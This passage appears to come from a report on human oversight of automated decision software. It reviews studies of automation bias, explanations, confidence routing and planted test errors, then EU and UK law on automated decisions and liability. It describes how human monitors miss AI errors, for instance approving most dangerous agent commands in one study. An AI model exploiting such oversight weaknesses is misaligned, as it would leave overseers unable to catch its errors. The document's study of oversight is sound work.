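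In child protection, too, the outcome that software can predict may not be the one that matters. The first Allegheny model predicted both whether a child would go into care and whether somebody would report the family again. The county later dropped the prediction of new reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from the county's human services department. For example, a hotline worker who ignored a high score because a feuding neighbour kept calling would have been wrong by the county's first standard but right by its later one. De-Arteaga and colleagues had to judge correctness by the original scores. Grimon and Mills could use hospital records, which measure harm to children more directly than any score.

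## What makes human checking work better

An employer can change what reviewers see, when they see it and which cases reach them. Most of these changes affect how often reviewers follow the software, which is easy to mistake for better judgement. Suppose the benefits office puts a banner above every flag saying the software makes mistakes, and officers become 10 percentage points more likely to reject any flag, right or wrong. If 900 of 1,000 flags are correct, the officers reject ten more incorrect flags, but also 90 more correct ones.

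A more useful measure is the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. An officer who follows 80% of both has a gap of zero and can't tell right advice from wrong. The banner doesn't change the gap, no matter how many errors it helps to catch.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or too expensive. Everyone saw a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers picked the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. Some saw written explanations, and some saw both.

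Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of their decisions. They rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of decisions and right advice in 20.8%. Overriding at random would have rejected wrong advice in 7.6% of decisions, so people did only slightly better than chance at choosing what to reject.

| Participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
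| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 12 | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 8 | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 12 | 64% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 13 | 67% |

The fullest display raised accuracy by five points but hardly changed the gap. People followed the AI more, which helped because the AI was usually right. They would have done even better, at 75% accuracy, if they had copied its every verdict.

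Showing people the separate verdicts on a car affected their decisions only when the verdicts agreed. People then rejected 25% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they couldn't see the agreement. But both verdicts came from the same model, and the researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 75% whether or not the verdicts agreed. Disagreement therefore didn't make an error more likely in this experiment, and participants had no feedback from which to learn what it meant. In a real system, disagreement might be a useful warning.

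### Explanations

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so its explanations may not help people see when it has gone wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong.

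| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| An argument that it was right | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 21 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this, because people who saw the full reasoning had the same gap between how often they accepted right answers and wrong ones, and the same overall accuracy, about 60%. People who saw the arguments for and against accepted fewer wrong answers, which would matter where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so the seven-point difference could easily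 be due to chance.

The one-sided argument was the most popular. In 83% of cases, participants said it helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. But a different model had written the argument after the AI had answered. An office that chooses explanations by asking staff which ones they find helpful could easily pick the wrong kind.

Explanations work better when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report five studies in which 731 people looked for the way out of a maze. An AI suggested one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

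In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. People could easily solve a small maze themselves, so the route saved them little work. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they had the route. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions. A written list of turns, which takes far more effort to check, helped less than the drawn route. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer paid more.

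This fits the earlier calculation, in which a £2 check was worth its cost only if more than 2.5% of flags were wrong. If the explanation links straight to the payslip and cuts the cost of a check to 20 pence, that threshold falls to 0.25%. The Los Angeles court assistant similarly quoted the passage and linked to the page.

Few decisions come with evidence as clear as a line through a wall. Mishra and colleagues' explanations described how the AI had reached its verdict but added no evidence about the car, so a buyer who doubted the verdict had nothing new to check.

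The format of an AI's explanation may matter even for experts. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists who were given different kinds of explanation. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made doctors more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice, since asking the model for it also made the model's answers five points more accurate. Spitzer and colleagues report that their findings about format held up in further checks.

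### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept wrong answers because they haven't thought about the case, an office could make them decide before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call this "cognitive forcing", a term that also covers making people wait for the answer or click to reveal it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing made people follow the AI's advice less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) similarly concludes from this line of research that forcing reduces over-reliance without making reliance more appropriate.

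People who have already formed a view tend to keep it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of data from earlier experiments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. This 14-point gap is about the same as the car buyers', but the people in these experiments relied on the AI much less.

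The AI disagreed with people's first answers and was right in about 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in about 13%. When people switched to the AI's answer, they corrected about seven answers in every 100 and spoiled between two and three. If they had switched every time, they would have corrected 21 and spoiled 13, a larger net gain of eight. Keeping their first answers protected people from most of the wrong advice, but they missed more corrections than they avoided errors because the AI was more often right than wrong when it disagreed.

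Deciding first also saves no time, because an officer who needs ten minutes to reach an independent view of a claim still spends ten minutes, then more time comparing that view with the software's flag. Spitzer and colleagues cite medical research in which suggestions helped doctors who saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little for those who saw them afterwards. Deciding first makes most sense where people are about as accurate as the software or where the office needs them to keep their skills.

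### Confidence scores and warnings

Software can warn people about particular cases instead of slowing them down on every one. The simplest warning is a low confidence score. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real accuracy but didn't improve their decisions. Among answers with the same score, people still couldn't tell which were wrong.

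Qazi and colleagues had better results with doctors. After the trial in which 44 doctors did worse with erroneous advice, the researchers recruited 72 others with training in AI and gave each six written cases. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically serious errors. Half the doctors, chosen at random, also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, averaged across three language models from different families.

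Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the more promising results on warnings, because the participants were professionals and the cues took very little of their time. But the trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

The cues would probably help less in a hospital, where far less than half of the advice is likely to be wrong. If the whole gain came from cases with wrong advice, it would shrink to less than one point when 5% of the advice was wrong. The cues could even lower accuracy if they also made doctors doubt good advice. Suppose they raised the rejection rate by 20 points for wrong advice and five points for right advice, and that rejecting wrong advice always led to the right diagnosis and rejecting right advice always led to a wrong one. Accuracy would rise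 by 7.5 points if half the advice was wrong and fall by nearly four if 5% was.

False alarms are a related problem. Imagine a traffic light that turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. Among 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, it gives 40 justified warnings and 95 false ones. A doctor who investigates each red light will find no error about 70% of the time, and may stop investigating.

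The traffic light also depends on the other models not making the same mistake as ChatGPT. They are likely to avoid an error that a researcher has inserted into a good answer, but less likely to avoid ChatGPT's natural mistakes, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. If three models shared the mistake, the light would turn green. FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions* lists a single site, in Lahore, and requires doctors to have had at least ten hours of training in language models. Doctors with no training might read the colours differently.

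### Learning the system's mistakes

People might learn which cases to doubt without a traffic light if they found out after each decision whether the software was right. Very few experiments have given them this feedback. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies behind Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people with AI usually do worse than the better of the two alone. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback. Only ten studies gave any participants the right answers as they went along.

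When people had explanations but no feedback, people and AI together performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they performed 0.30 better. This suggests that people can learn from feedback which explanations to believe. However, the 0.30 figure comes from 24 comparisons and has a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied the feedback, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. In three studies with more detailed data, people learned to follow a better AI only when the cases contained useful clues about when to do so.

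Feedback is much harder to provide at work. An officer who wrongly confirms a flag finds out only if the claimant appeals, and one who wrongly dismisses a flag may never find out. The office could thoroughly investigate a random sample of claims and tell officers the results. But if 5% of flags are wrong, an officer who gets results for 30 flagged claims will see about one or two errors, too few to show that the software makes mistakes about people who have recently moved house.

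If 20 officers pool their results, they will have about 30 errors to study and may see a pattern. The office should also show them correct flags on recent movers, because officers who see only the mistakes could learn to reject every flag of that type.

### Planted test errors

Some errors are so rare that people can't learn to spot them even from pooled results. Airport screeners have this problem, since most will never see a bomb in a real bag. X-ray systems at many airports therefore occasionally add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag, then reveal that it was a test. The screener gets practice and feedback, and the airport learns what share of the test weapons its staff catch.

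When AI researchers plant errors, they mostly do it to measure how people behave. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) recommends controlled studies with planted errors to find out whether people check fluent, persuasive answers. Anthropic ran a study of this kind on permission requests, and people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

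The benefits office could do the same by adding 20 false test flags a month to its usual 1,000 flags. If officers reject 12 of the 20, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. After ten months and 200 test flags, the margin is about seven points. The catch rate is far more informative than an agreement rate. The software would have to cancel any test flag that an officer confirmed, so that no claimant lost money.

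Planting errors takes up officers' time with invented cases, and officers may resent the tests if managers use them for discipline. They may also become too suspicious, like the radiologists whose test contained unusually many cancers. An office that plants errors should therefore measure how many correct flags its officers reject.

Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If every test flag involves two claimants with the same name, officers will get good at catching that error but not necessarily others. The tests can't include failures nobody has foreseen, such as the three-payday error.

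### Combining independent judgments

The remedies so far leave a person to decide whether to believe the AI, which people find difficult. Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested a workflow that avoids this decision. A person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, also working without AI advice, decides.

They simulated this workflow by pairing up the answers of people who had worked alone, using more than 41,000 judgments from the ten datasets. The workflow beat giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain was almost nothing in one dataset and 6.6 points in another. The workflow also usually beat AI advice with explanations. The exceptions came from an experiment on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone did barely better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

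The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, except that the second person votes only when needed. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent:

accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where both people would be right, and the second covers cases where the AI and only one person would be right. For example, if each person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time, the vote is right 92.8% of the time and needs a second person in 26% of cases. If each person is right 70% of the time, the vote is right only 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

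For the vote to be as accurate as the AI alone, people have to be right at least 75% of the time if the AI is 90% accurate, and about 91% of the time if it is 99% accurate. As AI improves, this workflow will stop adding accuracy in more and more jobs, though employers may still want it for legal reasons or to maintain people's skills.

The tiebreakers weren't much better than advised people at telling when the AI was right. They sided with it in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 18 points, compared with 14 for advised people. The main difference was that the tiebreakers sided with the AI far more often. On these averages, the workflow produced about the same net number of corrections as always siding with the AI would have.

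The tiebreaker workflow also did worse than the usual arrangement when the AI was wrong, by about 12 points. People tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI, so the tiebreaker often made the same mistake, whereas someone who already has the right answer usually keeps it after seeing wrong advice. An office worried mainly about a rare, disastrous AI error should be wary of this workflow, even if it improves average results.

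Tiebreaks add considerable work because the two sides disagreed in about a third of cases on average, and in up to 49% for one task. At the average rate, 1,000 claims would need about 330 extra reviews to get 45 more decisions right. If each review took ten minutes, each extra right decision would take about 75 minutes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled staff for the tiebreaks, which would make the extra time more productive. Nobody in their study worked this way, so the study didn't test whether first reviewers would become careless once they knew a colleague might settle the case.

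### Sending doubtful cases to people

An office can save time by letting the software handle the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to officers. This works only if the software is less confident when it is wrong.

Suppose the software decides 1,000 claims and gets 900 right. The office sends officers the 200 decisions with the lowest confidence scores. The officers correct 80% of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 5% of the right ones.

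| The software's confidence | Errors among the 200 | Corrected | New errors | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually lower when it is wrong | 80 | 64 | 6 | 958 |
| Unrelated to whether it is wrong | 20 | 16 | 9 | 907 |
| Usually higher when it is wrong | 5 | 4 | 10 | 894 |

The officers are equally skilled and do the same amount of work in each row. When confidence is unrelated to errors, using it to pick the 200 claims is no better than picking them at random, and 80 wrong decisions go out unreviewed. When the software is most confident about its mistakes, the review makes the results worse. Good routing may also help officers stay alert, since two in five of the decisions they review are wrong, compared with one in ten in the second row.

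The second row is realistic for some current systems. The most accurate agent in Princeton University's reliability tests was barely better than chance at being more confident when it succeeded than when it failed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The study compared the model's answers with those of more than 420 people on questions that tested knowledge, long documents, factual accuracy and the detection of deception. The AI alone got 68.9% right and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. The best method of routing questions between the AI and people by confidence got 69.3%.

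That is four more right answers in every 1,000, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. But the AI's confidence didn't show which questions those were. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's. It rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right but by only five where the AI was wrong, and the smaller increase was not statistically significant. Sending people hard cases along with the AI's suggestions can therefore bring back the over-reliance that routing was meant to avoid. The participants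 were not experts, and specialists might do better on the technical questions.

An office can test whether its software's confidence is useful by having officers also check a random sample of the confident cases. If 100 confident claims contain two or three errors, as in the first row of the table, the routing is working, but if they contain ten, it isn't. Checking the sample leaves less time for doubtful claims, but without it nobody would notice if the software started making errors in confident cases involving a new kind of claimant.

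An office could also choose which cases people check by type, rather than only by confidence. In one set of deception tasks, Xu and colleagues found that people were better at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. People were slightly more accurate than the AI on that set, 83% compared with 82%, but far behind on most others. Choosing by type might make use of such differences, but the office would first have to measure what its staff are better at.

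## What the law expects of human overseers

Laws on automated decisions rarely require an employer to find out how many of the software's errors its staff catch. Most require a person to take part, and some add that the person must be competent or that their involvement must be meaningful. An employer can therefore comply even if its staff don't notice the software's errors.

### Decisions by software alone

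Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

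Article 22 covers fixed rules as well as AI, so it would apply to a European copy of MiDAS, which accused people of fraud without any human decision. Its weak point is the word "solely". In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan (not the Green who wrote about the Uber crash) notes that, read literally, the word exempts any decision with even a nominal human step, which gives organisations a reason to have someone rubber-stamp decisions. European regulators reject the literal reading in their guidance and don't accept a token gesture as human involvement.

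The EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders scores for how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA wouldn't explain in detail how it had calculated that person's score, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the score. The lender hadn't calculated it, and the agency would have had no duty to explain it because the agency hadn't made the decision.

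The judgment doesn't define "strongly". A lender that refuses 97% of people with low scores may be copying the score, or its staff may have reached the same view from bank statements. To tell which, someone would have to give some loan officers the file without the score and compare their decisions with those of officers who saw it. The case involved two separate companies, though the reasoning seems equally sound when one organisation produces the score and its own employee signs the letter.

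In February 2025, the court ruled in the case of a customer who had been refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian mobile phone company because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough.

Article 22 may still change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, warns that automation could become lawful only because a business model depends on it. This could apply,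 for example, to an online lender with no loan officers.

An early compromise draft among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU, which represents those states, agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations have to wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The original Article 22 therefore remained in force in early December 2026.

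### The UK's looser rule

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules took effect in February 2026. For most personal data, an organisation may now let software make a significant decision alone if it informs the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. The old prohibition still applies mainly to sensitive data, such as health records.

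The British wording is stricter in one respect. It treats a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement", so a decision still counts as solely automated if an officer clicks "confirm" without looking. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Suppose a benefits office wants to stop payments overnight because of fraud flags. Under the EU rule, the office would need a law that authorises this and protects claimants. British data protection law would generally allow it, provided the flags didn't use health data and the office had staff to hear objections. Claimants' protection would then depend on the objections procedure. Michigan's procedure failed because notices went to online accounts that people no longer checked.

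### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires a human overseer and sets out what that person must be able to do. These requirements apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide on benefits, jobs or credit.

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page first requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

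The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Neither article limits the workload. An officer who has to clear 200 flags in four hours has 72 seconds for each, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that counts as "necessary support".

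Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They argue that it wrongly gives the provider the duty to make awareness of that bias possible, because over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system, partly for reasons the provider doesn't control, such as how that organisation runs its work. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving bias may require knowing what the right decision was. They want the technical standards that will add detail to the Act to refer to current research.

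Awareness looks like a weak remedy for over-trust. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in the limits of language models and still did much worse when the advice was wrong.

Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because Skitka's pairs, who watched the instruments together, did no better than individuals. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this requirement if they consider it disproportionate. A false match is especially dangerous when these authorities act on it, because it can lead to someone being detained.

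These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national enforcement arrangements were running late.

Systems already in use by then are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to meet Article 14. A benefits office that did the same would have 32 months after the duties begin to comply. The amendment also weakened a rule on training. Employers previously had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to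 take measures to support that understanding.

The Act also leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. It would have covered the Dutch tax office's risk model, but not Robodebt's averaging formula and probably not Horizon.

Gig workers have stronger formal rights. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, points to the EU's Platform Work Directive, which has its own rules on human oversight and review. Delivery and taxi apps must give overseers the authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Only a person may suspend or close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. Protecting overseers from punishment by their employer addresses a cause of over-reliance that a warning about automation bias can't address.

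### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green's main criticism is that policies requiring human oversight assume people can provide it. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

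Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what any of these policies require. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. When judges overrule algorithms, they usually make matters worse, as they did in the later bail study.

Green also argues that oversight makes faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. It doubted the score's accuracy and fairness, but trusted judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the problem the court was trying to avoid.

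Green doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that an algorithm is reliable, that it suits the decision and that staff can oversee it before using it for a high-stakes decision. Developers would test this oversight first with members of the public and then with the people who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve its use, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has to approve surveillance technology. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition.

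How much the software may do would depend on how well it performs and how much judgement the decision needs. MiDAS automated both checking whether wages exceed a limit and deciding whether a claimant lied on purpose. The first needs very little judgement, so a well-tested program could do it mostly alone, and too much human involvement might make the results worse. The second needs a lot, and Green would leave it to people unless rigorous tests showed that software helped them.

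Evidence since 2022 makes Green's first claim look too sweeping. The law students who used the Los Angeles court assistant did better than students working alone, and child-protection staff did well with risk scores they could ignore. But the evidence also strengthens his proposal, because results vary so much between designs that an office can't know whether its reviewers help until it tests them. The Los Angeles researchers have largely followed the order he proposed, starting with students before moving to court staff.

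A trial before launch, though, can include only errors that somebody has thought of, so it might not have shown how Allegheny County's staff would react when their scores went wrong. Green's rule also puts the burden of proof only on the new system. The Los Angeles court was already approving defective requests without AI, and keeping such a process until its replacement passes two rounds of tests and a vote does harm too.

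### Twelve assumptions

The EDPS reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 briefing, which lists twelve assumptions about oversight that the EDPS considers flawed and illustrates each with a case or study.

| Flawed assumption | Example |
|---|---|
| The system will only meet conditions it was built for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
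| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists did worse when given wrong suggestions |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises | Police in Durham, England, often followed a reoffending score |
| Operators have the authority to decide | Advisers on England's 2020 exam algorithm couldn't change how it was used |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system |
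| Operators have the means to override | Polish job centres discouraged or banned changes to a profiling result |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice misled clinicians |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Doctors often lacked the time or knowledge to challenge IBM's cancer software |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police lacked training in a domestic violence score |
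| Operators are able to do it | The Uber operator was distracted before the crash |
| Operators have the right intentions | Robodebt staff had targets that rewarded volume over accuracy |

The EDPS attributes the two 737 MAX crashes partly to over-reliance on automation, but the pilots tried to counteract the flight-control software, which Boeing had left out of their manuals. The crashes are better evidence that overseers need information about a system than that they trust it too much.

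The Polish case is the most useful for judging the law. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, so the software would have passed a test of whether a person could override it. But some managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Under the AI Act, the job centre would be in breach because the advisers lacked real authority, but an inspector who looked only at the software wouldn't find this.

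The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, enough information, real power to act and intentions that fit the role. The AI Act covers the first three in some form, but it has no rule against targets like Robodebt's, which gave staff a reason not to look for errors.

### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a *moral crumple zone*, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

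One of Elish's cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. They made serious mistakes, and much of the blame fell on them. The EDPS quotes Elish as saying that people don't do well when they "must jump into an emergency situation at the last minute".

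The Uber crash in Tempe had a similar aftermath. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they later charged the operator with negligent homicide. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". According to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

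Blaming the nearest person is sometimes right. Feldman, the lawyer with the invented cases, had a list of his errors before he filed two more documents with false citations. It seems fair to ask whether someone could have prevented the harm with the time, information and authority they had. Feldman could easily have done so, while an officer looking at a three-payday flag could not. The Uber operator, whose job made inattention likely, falls between them.

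### Harms nobody could foresee

Negligence law can also shift blame towards the overseer. An injured person usually has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of harm a reasonable person would have foreseen. The officer's lapse is easy to describe, since the payslip was in the file and the officer didn't open it. It is much harder to describe what a developer did wrong if nobody knew the model would misjudge app drivers until it did.

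In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand expressed the standard of care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose a fault would cause losses of £2 million, and a test costing £50,000 would reveal it. Skipping the test is negligent if the chance of the fault is above 2.5%. With a complex model, nobody may know this probability, or even that the test would be worth running.

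Courts don't require a defendant to foresee the exact course of events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh, and a boy knocked one in. The explosion that burned him wasn't foreseeable, but burns from a lamp were, so he won. By the same reasoning, a firm that sells fraud-detection software can foresee that the software will flag innocent people, even if the firm can't foresee which ones.

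The victim would still have to identify a precaution that a careful firm would have taken. English negligence law also rarely compensates purely financial losses, so most people whose benefits had stopped would need another legal route. Rane's paradox is that if a developer can defend itself by pleading ignorance, it has a reason not to look for faults.

Strict liability avoids part of this problem, because the victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. A new EU directive on product liability applies it to software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume one once the victim shows that it is likely. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but not a stopped benefit payment. Unless a member state has removed the defence, the producer can escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge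 at the time could not have revealed the defect, so foreseeability still matters for the least predictable failures.

### Reasons for review besides accuracy

Suppose careful tests showed that an office's reviewers made its decisions slightly less accurate. There could still be good reasons to keep human review.

One legal expectation is that people get a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. At a hearing, a claimant can present facts that the software lacks and argue that the rule itself is wrong. Robodebt's software could have calculated every average correctly, and its victims would still have needed a court that could find the averaging unlawful.

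Another is respect for the individual. Green cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising, and a philosophical argument that justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. A claimant who missed an appointment to attend a child's funeral has broken the rule, and somebody needs the power to excuse it. Green stops short of supporting a general right to a human decision, which seems sensible, since few people would want an officer to deliberate over whether two numbers match.

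Human review can also make clear who has to answer for a decision. An official who must give reasons can face questions from a judge, a journalist or a member of parliament. That official should have the power to change the system, or they will take the blame for faults they cannot fix.

None of these reasons supports having a person approve decisions without reviewing them. If an officer signs a decision without opening the file, the claimant gains no dignity from the signature and may be worse off for believing that somebody reviewed the case. The subpostmasters had hearings in open court, but many of them could say little because the courts presumed that the computer was working.

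These purposes also affect when a human should review a decision. Suppose an office is about to stop 1,000 payments, 50 of them wrongly. If officers review every case, they will find an error in at most one of every 20. Suppose instead that they review only the cases in which the claimant objects, and that 30 of the 50 wrongly judged claimants and 38 of the others object. The officers will then have 68 cases to review, of which 44% are wrong. Each will include the claimant's own account, which the software did not have.

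That leaves 20 innocent people who never object. Green criticises rights to human review after a decision because many people lack the means or knowledge to use them, and those who do use them may wait a long time for a remedy. The office could avoid much of this harm by continuing to pay until it has heard the objections, and by phoning the people who don't reply.
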